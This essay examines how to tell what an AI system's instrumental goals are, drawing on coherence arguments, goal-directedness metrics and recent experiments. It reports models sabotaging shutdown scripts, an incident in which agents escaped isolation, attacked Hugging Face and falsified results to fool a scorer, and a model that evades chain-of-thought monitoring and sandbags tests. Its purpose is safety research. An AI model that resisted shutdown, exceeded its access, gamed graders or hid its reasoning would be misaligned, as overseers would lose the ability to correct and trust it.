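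The test would work on any kind of mind, but too many things pass it. Even a marble passes, because it ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever you drop it. An agent that always ends up making ice cream also always gets milk, and its freezer always warms the room. All three outcomes pass, although the ice cream is an end, the milk is a means and the warmth is a side effect. Armstrong says that an AI would stop accumulating power if it found a better way to achieve its goals. We could check the milk in a similar way, by giving the agent a supply of ready-made ice cream and seeing whether it still collects milk. But this shows what the milk is for only if we are right that ice cream is the end.

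### Any behaviour fits some goal

It is always possible to find an end that fits, which is a problem for anyone who wants to find the right one.

The problem came up in a debate about consistent preferences. An agent that prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee will pay a little for each swap and end up with its original drink and less money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if it maximised expected utility. Some writers on AI risk inferred that a superintelligence would be goal-directed, because it wouldn't waste its resources by trading in circles.

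In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't follow. Maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, he argued, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent could always have a utility function that ranks exactly what it did above everything else. For example, a broken robot that lies on the floor and twitches has done as well as it possibly could if its actual series of twitches has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0.

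This is a particular problem for instrumental goals, because if any utility function is allowed, whoever describes a system can decide which of its steps are instrumental. Suppose a robot takes a key, opens a door and collects a reward. Its behaviour fits a utility function that depends only on the reward, which makes taking the key a means. It also fits one that assigns 1 to doing these three things in that order, which makes taking the key part of the end.

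*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between consistency and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with him. By goal-directed she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Consistency could push an agent towards such behaviour. If an agent pays only to end up back where it started, it loses something it cares about, so it has a reason to change, and the change makes it better at getting what it wants.

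But this pressure affects only agents that already care about outcomes. A robot that wanted to act at random from moment to moment would lose nothing it cared about by paying for pointless swaps. We therefore need a separate reason to think that a system cares about outcomes. One such reason may be training that rewards a model only when its final answer is right.

### Scoring how much a goal helps us predict

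A stricter approach is to credit a system with a goal only to the extent that the goal helps us predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to turn Dennett's idea of as-if goals into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Entropy here is a measure of randomness.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. It can see where the cheese is, and it goes towards it 80% of the time. To work out how goal-directed the mouse is towards cheese, we take three steps:

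1. For each rate at which a mouse could succeed in getting the cheese, find the most random policy with that success rate. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how good it is at getting cheese.
2. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse does.
3. Compare its predictions with guessing at random.

For a single decision, the score is:

MEG = max E[log P(action) − log(1/k)]

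P(action) is the probability the policy gave to the action the mouse took, and k is the number of available actions. E is the average over what the mouse does, and "max" means we use the policy from step 2. If there are several decisions, we add up their scores.

Here the best policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5, or −0.69, which is 0.19 lower.

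| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the highest score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could make its score negative instead.

The researchers deal with the triviality objection by scoring goals about things other than the system's own actions. If goals about actions were allowed, every policy without randomness could get the highest score, and the twitching robot would be perfectly goal-directed towards twitching. For the same reason, the researchers say that scoring a language model on the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. A system always scores zero on goals about things it can't affect, so the robot scores zero on the goal of getting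 coffee.

An experiment shows how an imputed goal can differ from the real one. The researchers calculated optimal policies for a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal area while the wind blows it towards a cliff. As they made the goal area larger, the score for the actual goal fell, because more policies would have reached it and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. When they searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so it behaved as if its goal were to reach only that part, although any other part would have been just as good.

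MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about instrumental goals. If an agent can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the outcome. If our robot can affect the reward only by opening the door, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the door as towards the reward. This helps when the end is far in the future, because we can look for evidence of it in what the agent does now. But we can't tell from the score whether the robot wants the door open for its own sake, so the researchers call such goals "pseudo-terminal". An agent with several routes to its end may have no pseudo-terminal goals, just as a commuter who takes whichever road is clear won't seem especially keen on any one of them.

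The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggested in 2024 that studying the inside of a network could reveal its goals more reliably, but they thought the methods for doing so were still at an early stage.

### Is there a goal inside?

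Looking inside a system for its final goals will help only if it has some. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, questions whether it would. The essay mainly disputes an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pursues its own ends while pretending to share ours. According to this argument, there are far more possible schemers than non-schemers, because a schemer could have almost any goal but a non-schemer must have a benign one.

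Belrose and Pope reject this way of counting. They also argue against goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct part of a system, like a slot that could contain "coffee" or "tea" while everything else stayed the same. They think of goals as ways of summarising behaviour. Belrose later explained that their argument against goal realism was a fallback. The counting argument already fails if you don't accept that all possible goals should be treated as equally likely. Goal realism matters only if you want to rescue the counting argument by counting the possible contents of the slot.

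The disagreement matters for instrumental goals whatever we think about scheming. If there are slots, a subgoal could be the content of one, and we could find out what put it there. If goals only summarise behaviour, "the robot took the key in order to open the door" can only mean that the robot would have behaved differently if, for example, the door had been open.

Some critics replied that general-purpose search would need a goal slot, and that training may favour such search because it is compact. One critic thought Belrose and Pope were probably mostly right about language models but wrong about people.

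Both sides could be right about different systems. We can redirect the planning robot from the key-and-door example by changing only the value of the reward, since it then works out everything else again, but to redirect the habit robot we have to change its stored value for every situation. So the planning robot has something like a goal slot and the habit robot doesn't, though they behave identically until something changes. A real network may fall somewhere in between, and researchers could find out by looking for the smallest internal change that redirects everything it does.

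In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a less demanding search. He suggests interpreting AI systems as having attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that the door is open, even if those attitudes aren't exactly like human beliefs and desires. A generalised desire might move a system to make a proposition true but involve no feeling, and last only for a single conversation. Chalmers would like researchers to build tools for "thought logging", or recording a system's attitudes over time.

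This would suit Bostrom's alien system much better than a search for human desires. But to find an instrumental goal, we would need to know more than which attitudes the system had. We might learn from a log that it wanted the door open, wanted the reward, and expected opening the door to lead to the reward. It could still want the door open for some other reason. To find out, we would have to change its attitude to the reward and see whether its attitude to the door changed as well.

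### Do more capable systems act more as if they had one goal?

If capable systems increasingly behaved as if they had a single goal, we could hope to know what their instrumental goals were for. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea, examining whether an AI system that fails is consistently pursuing the wrong goal or is a "hot mess" whose actions don't further any goal.

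They asked each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
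|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model in the last row makes the smallest errors but is the most incoherent. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the same calculation that compares probabilities.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. When the researchers divided the answers to each science question into those with longer and shorter reasoning, the longer ones were more incoherent, although about as many of them were correct. The fact that harder questions take longer therefore doesn't fully explain the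 pattern. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected, which does little to suggest a stable wish to survive.

Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

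Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their study measures how consistent a system's mistakes are, which is at best indirect evidence about whether it has one goal. Someone who badly wants to answer a hard question correctly, but has to guess, can give a different wrong answer each time, so all of her error could be variance even though her goal never changes. An agent can also vary its means and still reliably reach its end, like a commuter who takes whichever road is clear.

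It also used tasks with clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the training objectives for these tasks were not seriously wrong. They worry that if a training objective is badly specified, the consistent errors it causes would come to dominate as models improved. This is the situation people worry about most. The models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

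Some of the incoherence may also be easy to remove. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers would cut the variance of the model in the middle row of the table from 4 to 1, and its incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues argue that an agent usually can't do this in the real world, because it can't undo its actions and try again. But an agent could often compare several plans before acting.

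Whether an AI system comes to optimise a fixed goal depends on what developers train for, not on how rare such systems are. One theoretical argument is that they make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems, so we shouldn't expect AI to become one without considerable effort. But systems that write good English are also a tiny share of all possible systems, and training produces those. Developers also put considerable effort into training AI systems to complete long tasks.

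### Ends that come from outside

Perhaps the goals come from the people who make and use the system, so we don't need to find them in the system itself. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) thinks of AI systems as complicated artefacts whose ends come from design, training and use. Aristotle distinguished artefacts from natural things, which have their own principle of change. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping on because the carpenter made it for that and people use it that way.

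Aristotle called a means hypothetically necessary when a given end requires it. Bricks, for example, are necessary only if there is to be a certain kind of house. Similarly, if people give a system an end that takes a long time to achieve, and resources are limited, getting resources may become necessary even if no designer wanted it. Fourie also allows for accidents. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. Training data, users' requests and computer networks can likewise combine to produce behaviour that nobody aimed at.

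This account works even if the system has no desires, consistent preferences or goal slot. We can tell what an AI is for by looking at the people who make and use it. The account also explains how an AI's ends can conflict, because a training objective, a company's policy and a user's request can each give it a different one.

But hypothetical necessity is closer to a requirement than to a goal. A house needs bricks even if nobody is working on the building site. Hypothetical necessity resembles a landmark, a fact that must be true at some point in every successful plan. In both cases, we learn what must happen for the end to come about, but not whether the system does anything because of that. Behaviour that arises by accident is even further from being a goal, since by Fourie's description it isn't for the sake of anything.

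The goal that people impose on a system can also be the wrong one for explaining what it does. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the end of the level wherever the coin was. If we take its goal from its makers, running to the right was a means of getting the coin, and the agent should have stopped doing it when the coin was elsewhere. We can predict its behaviour only by looking at what it had learned.

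Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features of AI systems that developers can manage but not eliminate. This is more pessimistic than his argument requires. If a means is necessary only given a certain end, we can remove the need for it by changing the end. Fourie himself suggests shortening the period over which AI systems plan, so that acquiring resources and staying on become less necessary.

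### Many ends at once

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also thinks that an AI system's goals come from its users, but he expects a capable one to have many values of its own kind, learned from human writing. He argues that living things have many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as pain, taste, fear and curiosity, rather than calculating a single utility. Each mechanism responds to different circumstances. They often conflict, which he thinks makes organisms more adaptable and stops them from going to extremes.

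According to Heylighen, no agent could work out how best to serve a single overriding goal. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, and the real world is far less tidy than chess. An agent trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites and earthquakes, and replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would create more rust. An intelligent agent therefore needs values to determine what is relevant. A language model chooses each step for its plausibility in context, and Heylighen thinks that turning people into paperclips would never seem plausible.

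The calculation shows that no agent can examine every possibility, but an agent can pursue a single goal without doing so. AlphaZero aims only for the best result, and it plays better than any person while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. It learns which moves are worth considering by learning what leads to good results, so it needs no other final goals.

Choosing plausible steps doesn't rule out instrumental goals either. Each of GPT-4's hints at the word "banana" may have been a plausible continuation of the conversation, but what was plausible depended on whether a hint was still needed to achieve the end. Heylighen accepts that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for evidence with which to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks training could prevent this, which is a reason to hope that the model would reject a harmful means, but it could still have instrumental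 goals.

He is probably right that a capable system could have several final goals. If it always made the same trade-offs between them, we could treat them as parts of one utility function. Otherwise, whether something is instrumental may depend on which goal we ask about. Heylighen gives the example of people who eat freely when they are hungry and, when they aren't, remember that they want to lose weight. Suppose one of them locks up the biscuits after dinner to help her lose weight. By midnight she wants to eat them, so the lock is now an obstacle and she looks for the key. We can describe both actions, but there may be no single goal that both serve.

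Some means serve nearly all of an agent's goals. Suppose the coffee robot also wants to water the plants and feed the cat, and any one of these three goals is reason enough to keep itself from being switched off. If we guarantee that the coffee gets made, the robot still protects itself for the sake of the plants and the cat. It would stop only if we guaranteed all three. If it had hundreds of goals, we could never guarantee them all, and to an observer the robot would seem to value staying on for its own sake.

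Having many values could therefore make an agent more attached to certain means, even if it made the agent less extreme in pursuing any one end. The right values, like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, would protect us. A robot that cared about coffee, plants, cats and a thousand other things, but not people, would have no such reason to hold back.

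## What do tests on present AI systems show about reading their instrumental goals?

Researchers have already had to work out what AI systems were trying to achieve. If a language model disables the program that is about to switch it off, it matters whether the model was trying to survive, to finish its work or to follow an instruction it had misread. Such cases test whether people can identify the instrumental goals of an agent that isn't human.

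Present AI systems are in one respect an easy test of methods for reading instrumental goals. Language models learned from human writing, so they describe their plans in our words, and many of the ends they pursue come from people's instructions. Methods that work on them may not work on a mind whose language and ends did not come from people. But if the methods fail on language models, we have little reason to trust them on a less humanlike mind.

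### Models that resisted being switched off

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes experiments at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The researchers gave each model some simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that the computer it was running on would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models did this by changing or disabling the shutdown script, which let them go on to the remaining problems.

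The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Some readers thought the models were only confused, because they couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. The researchers then tried clearer wording, and resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when the instruction included "even if you have not completed the task".

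The researchers also looked for a wish to survive. When they warned models that the computer held their only copy and that the models would never run again, resistance rose substantially in every model tested. An agent that wanted to go on existing would be expected to respond this way, but the researchers think the models probably recognised the warning as fiction, and a model trained on many stories about AI may simply be imitating the AIs in them.

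In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar experiment and varied the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the researchers told the model | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
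| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down once you have submitted your answers | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The 7% figure makes Gemini look more resistant to shutdown than it was. The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if Gemini only tried to save its answers first, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The third version gave shutdown priority, but it also added an instruction to keep requesting tasks, because Gemini had sometimes stopped doing anything in the belief that this was how to let the shutdown happen. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from a better explanation of how to comply.

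The last row is the most useful for identifying an instrumental goal. The models let the computer shut down once the maths is finished. The coffee robot also allows shutdown once its coffee is guaranteed, because it values staying on only as a means to that end.

The third and fourth versions resemble outcome devaluation. Staying on would still have helped the model finish the problems, but finishing them had become less important than complying. The resistance disappeared, as we would expect if the model had resisted in order to finish the problems.

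The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. They acknowledged that the models might have a mild preference for staying switched on that is too weak to show when an instruction opposes it.

### A means to what?

Unclear instructions and instrumental goals are compatible explanations. The instructions left the models with finishing the maths as an end, and some models then treated preventing the shutdown as a means to it. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made roughly this point, and thought it more accurate to say that the models saw how staying on would help but didn't find this compelling enough to override an explicit order.

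Another commenter distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model works out that being off would stop it from doing its current task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. This commenter thought instruction-following and narrow convergence were enough to explain the results. The first commenter replied that there was no real difference, because a model that repeats the narrow reasoning in enough situations will end up preserving itself in general.

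The narrow kind may well lead to the general kind, but they are different. Only the narrow kind clearly passes the tests for an instrumental goal, because it goes away when the task no longer requires it. If an AI still tended to stay on after losing every task this could serve, the tendency would be a habit or a final goal, even if it began as a means. That might be more dangerous, but looking for means-end reasoning would not reveal it.

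Palisade's researchers agree that the models were largely trying to finish the task, and say they never claimed to have found a general wish to survive. They say some models they tried still resisted when shutdown was given priority. They also warn that somebody who searches hard enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so one successful prompt doesn't show why a model behaved as it did.

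*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later Palisade study of 13 models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. It was still 67% when the prompt told Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

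Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The study used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He adds that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in Google DeepMind's experiments, but those experiments didn't include Grok 4. His caution about catastrophes is reasonable, but a harmless task is enough here because we only want to know whether anyone can tell what the resistance was for.

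The experiments suggest that staying on was a means to some other goal, but they don't show exactly which goal. A reader of the Palisade post suspected that the models were acting as if they were still in training, with a hidden grader marking their work. The reader rewrote the instructions as scoring rules, under which a model earned points for the maths unless it received a shutdown notice. After that, it could earn points only by letting the shutdown happen. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. With an added line like "you will never run again", no model avoided shutdown in more than two of 100 runs.

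These results fit a model that is trying to get a good score, but they also fit one that is trying to do what the user asks and now understands the request. The two goals lead to different behavior when a model can get a good score without doing the work. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents were looking for a way to do that.

### What were the agents at Hugging Face looking for?

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the agents, which were its own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to find out how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

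In the test, each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back some data as proof. The test's makers estimate that they unintentionally made this impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack.

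METR judged that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer would decide whether they had passed, although an obvious guess is that they wanted to steal the answers.

Part of the evidence is that the agents had worked out how to produce the data for any of the tasks within hours of setting up their main message board, about two days before the attack took off. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped there. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they needed a way to make a dishonest answer look honest, and information about the scorer would help with that.

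The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't included any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had. Anyone who knew this and assumed the agents knew it too would have found the attack pointless or invented another motive for it. The agents, like the woman who mixes petrol with tonic, can be understood only by knowing what they believed.

METR also had the agents' written reasoning. It used AI to analyse the records of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and to label each agent's apparent reasons:

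| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent reading an earlier attempt might be trying to learn how the scorer had judged it.

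The labels are weaker evidence than they appear from the numbers. METR didn't have time to inspect them carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The agents kept going after they had the answers, which is stronger evidence for METR's judgment.

### Separating the two motives

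The counterfactual test could do better than labels. Researchers would put agents in a sealed copy of the same situation, guarantee one of the things they might be after, and see whether they still attacked:

| What the agents receive | If they want only to understand the scorer | If they want only solutions | If either is reason enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full account of the scorer | They stop | They go on | They go on |
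| Solutions that use the intended flaw | They go on | They stop | They go on |
| Both | They stop | They stop | They stop |

The last column is the most likely to matter. Since 97 agents had the first label and 89 had the second, at least 86 had both. These agents might still attack if only one of the two motives were removed, just as Alice might still give to charity if she lost one of her three reasons. Only the last row would show that the two motives together explained the attack.

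The real events supply only part of the second row. The agents could produce the right data, but they didn't have worked solutions that used the intended flaw, and such a solution would have been worth stealing. However, many agents were already sure that no such solution existed for their task. Those agents had no reason to look for one, though they might still have wanted to read about other agents' attempts.

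The test has two obstacles here. OpenAI told METR that it had cut off access to the research model behind about 95% of the attackers, so neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run new experiments on it. The agents would also have to believe what they were told about the scorer, and they already held a false belief about how the scoring worked.

The test also assumes that researchers can name the outcome to guarantee. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting. The attack could still have been a means to an end, but to guarantee that end, researchers would have to decide what counted as useful, which the agents hadn't done.

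In other cases the reasoning was unusually clear. One agent had prepared an experiment that might reveal more about the scorer once the agent submitted its work. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of making a difference and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own result, so it deleted the experiment. We would expect an agent to give up an instrumental goal that threatens the end it serves. But other agents accepted almost certain failure to help the group learn something, so passing their own task can't have been the only end.

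### Valuing a state for where it leads

These investigations started from something an AI system did. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead asked language models what they preferred and checked whether the answers had the structure of means and ends.

They had each model choose between two outcomes at a time. They calculated a utility for every outcome from many such choices, allowing for some inconsistency. They then wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two possible starting states, two possible final states, and a probability of getting from each starting state to each final state.

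Suppose, for illustration, that a student who revises has a 70% chance of passing an exam and one who doesn't has a 20% chance. If revising matters only because of where it leads, its value should be:

V(revising) = 0.7 × R(pass) + 0.3 × R(fail)

Here R is the reward for each final state. If passing is worth 10 and failing 0, revising is worth 7 and not revising is worth 2. The researchers looked for the final rewards that best fitted all four of the model's utilities, and called the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss. A model that rated revising at 7, not revising at 2, passing at 10 and failing at 0 would have no loss. If it swapped the ratings for revising and not revising, perhaps because revising sounds unpleasant, the loss would be large.

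The loss fell substantially as models scored higher on a general knowledge test, which the researchers used to measure capability. As a check, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. The loss then stayed high even for capable models, so the method doesn't produce a good fit from just any set of numbers.

Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models treat intermediate states as means to an end. The result is good evidence that the models' ratings match how the world works. But the habit robot in the key-and-door example also had values that fitted perfectly, and it wasn't taking the key in order to do anything. A language model could have learned from human writing that revising and passing are both good, without rating revising highly because it leads to passing. A devaluation test would help, in which researchers told a model that passing this exam would now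 harm the student. If the model values revising as a means to passing, its rating of revising should drop straight away.

The measure can also fail to detect a real means to an end. A student who revises partly to pass and partly because she enjoys it might rate revising at 9 instead of 7, which would increase her loss. The ratings are also stated preferences about short descriptions, and they imperfectly predict what a model says in another format. In a separate test with open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had rated highest a little over 60% of the time.

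The same study offers a small check on instrumental convergence. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without force, but this didn't change with capability, and more capable models tended to be more opposed to power gained by coercion. If larger models value more things as means to other ends, we might have expected them to value power more, since it is useful for so many ends. More capable models were less willing to have their preferences changed in future, as Bostrom would predict, although the researchers say this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes. Developers train models to give acceptable answers to questions like these, so the ratings may reflect that training more than what the models would do to reach a goal.

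### Can we trust what a model writes about its reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If this chain of thought were a full and accurate record, we could read what each step was for, as a programmer could by printing the tree of goals from GPS.

What a model writes has sometimes been a good guide to its instrumental goals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply after the warning about shutdown, it always wrote that it had to finish its task or at least avoid losing its progress. The Google DeepMind researchers treated this as a hypothesis and changed the instructions to test it. The model's behaviour changed too, which supported the explanation it had written.

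The agents that attacked Hugging Face also wrote openly about tricking the scorer and altering the records of what they had done. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained small falsified results, which the agents had produced while testing how to do this. They showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, although a scorer with full access to the records could have read it. METR isn't sure why. OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that nobody grades their reasoning.

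Even an honest chain of thought can be hard to interpret. Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the runs in which it didn't comply at once, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after an advance warning. If Gemini thought the user wanted it to find a way round the shutdown, resisting was a means of pleasing the user, and an observer who saw only the sabotage would misread its goal. METR's investigators also struggled with the agents' terse notes, which other agents seemed to understand immediately.

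Explanations that a model gives afterwards are less reliable. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added two numbers. In the Palisade experiments, models often said they had sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task, but one claimed it had followed instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been told to do the opposite. Some models said they were ignoring the user's request because the developer's instructions took priority. When the researchers moved the request into the developer's instructions, the models resisted more often, so their explanation can't have been right.

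These were answers to questions, not chains of thought, which OpenAI doesn't release for o3. A chain of thought should be better evidence because the model writes it before acting and can use it to decide what to do. That advantage may not last. Several OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

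OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's technical report on Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, attributes this to the chain of thought containing less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to do this, which was reassuring because a model that can't choose what to write can't easily leave out its aims. Forkast, a news site, reports that this kind of control rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra.

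When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. Overall, it found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

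That last suggestion fits the role of subgoals in planning. A model can take one easy step without writing anything down, but to carry out a long plan it may need to record its next subgoal. If so, the chain of thought should be most informative about long plans, which are also the ones that worry people most. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical report's statement that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths". So the decline isn't confined to very short answers, though a long output doesn't always contain a long plan.

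A change in design could also reduce a model's need to write its plans down. Astra reportedly uses a looped network, which can pass information through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

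Monitorability is also too low a standard for identifying instrumental goals. A monitor that reads "I'll disable the shutdown script" can raise the alarm even if the chain of thought leaves out the reason for disabling it. To identify the instrumental goal, we need that reason too, and it has to be the one that led the model to act.

Researchers can check a model's written reason for its behaviour by changing the situation. If a model writes that it is resisting shutdown to finish its task, they can let it finish and see whether it still resists. Running these tests now, on models whose reasoning people can mostly read, would also show how often the test results agree with the written reasons. Researchers will need to know that before they rely on behavioural tests alone for a system that writes nothing they can understand.
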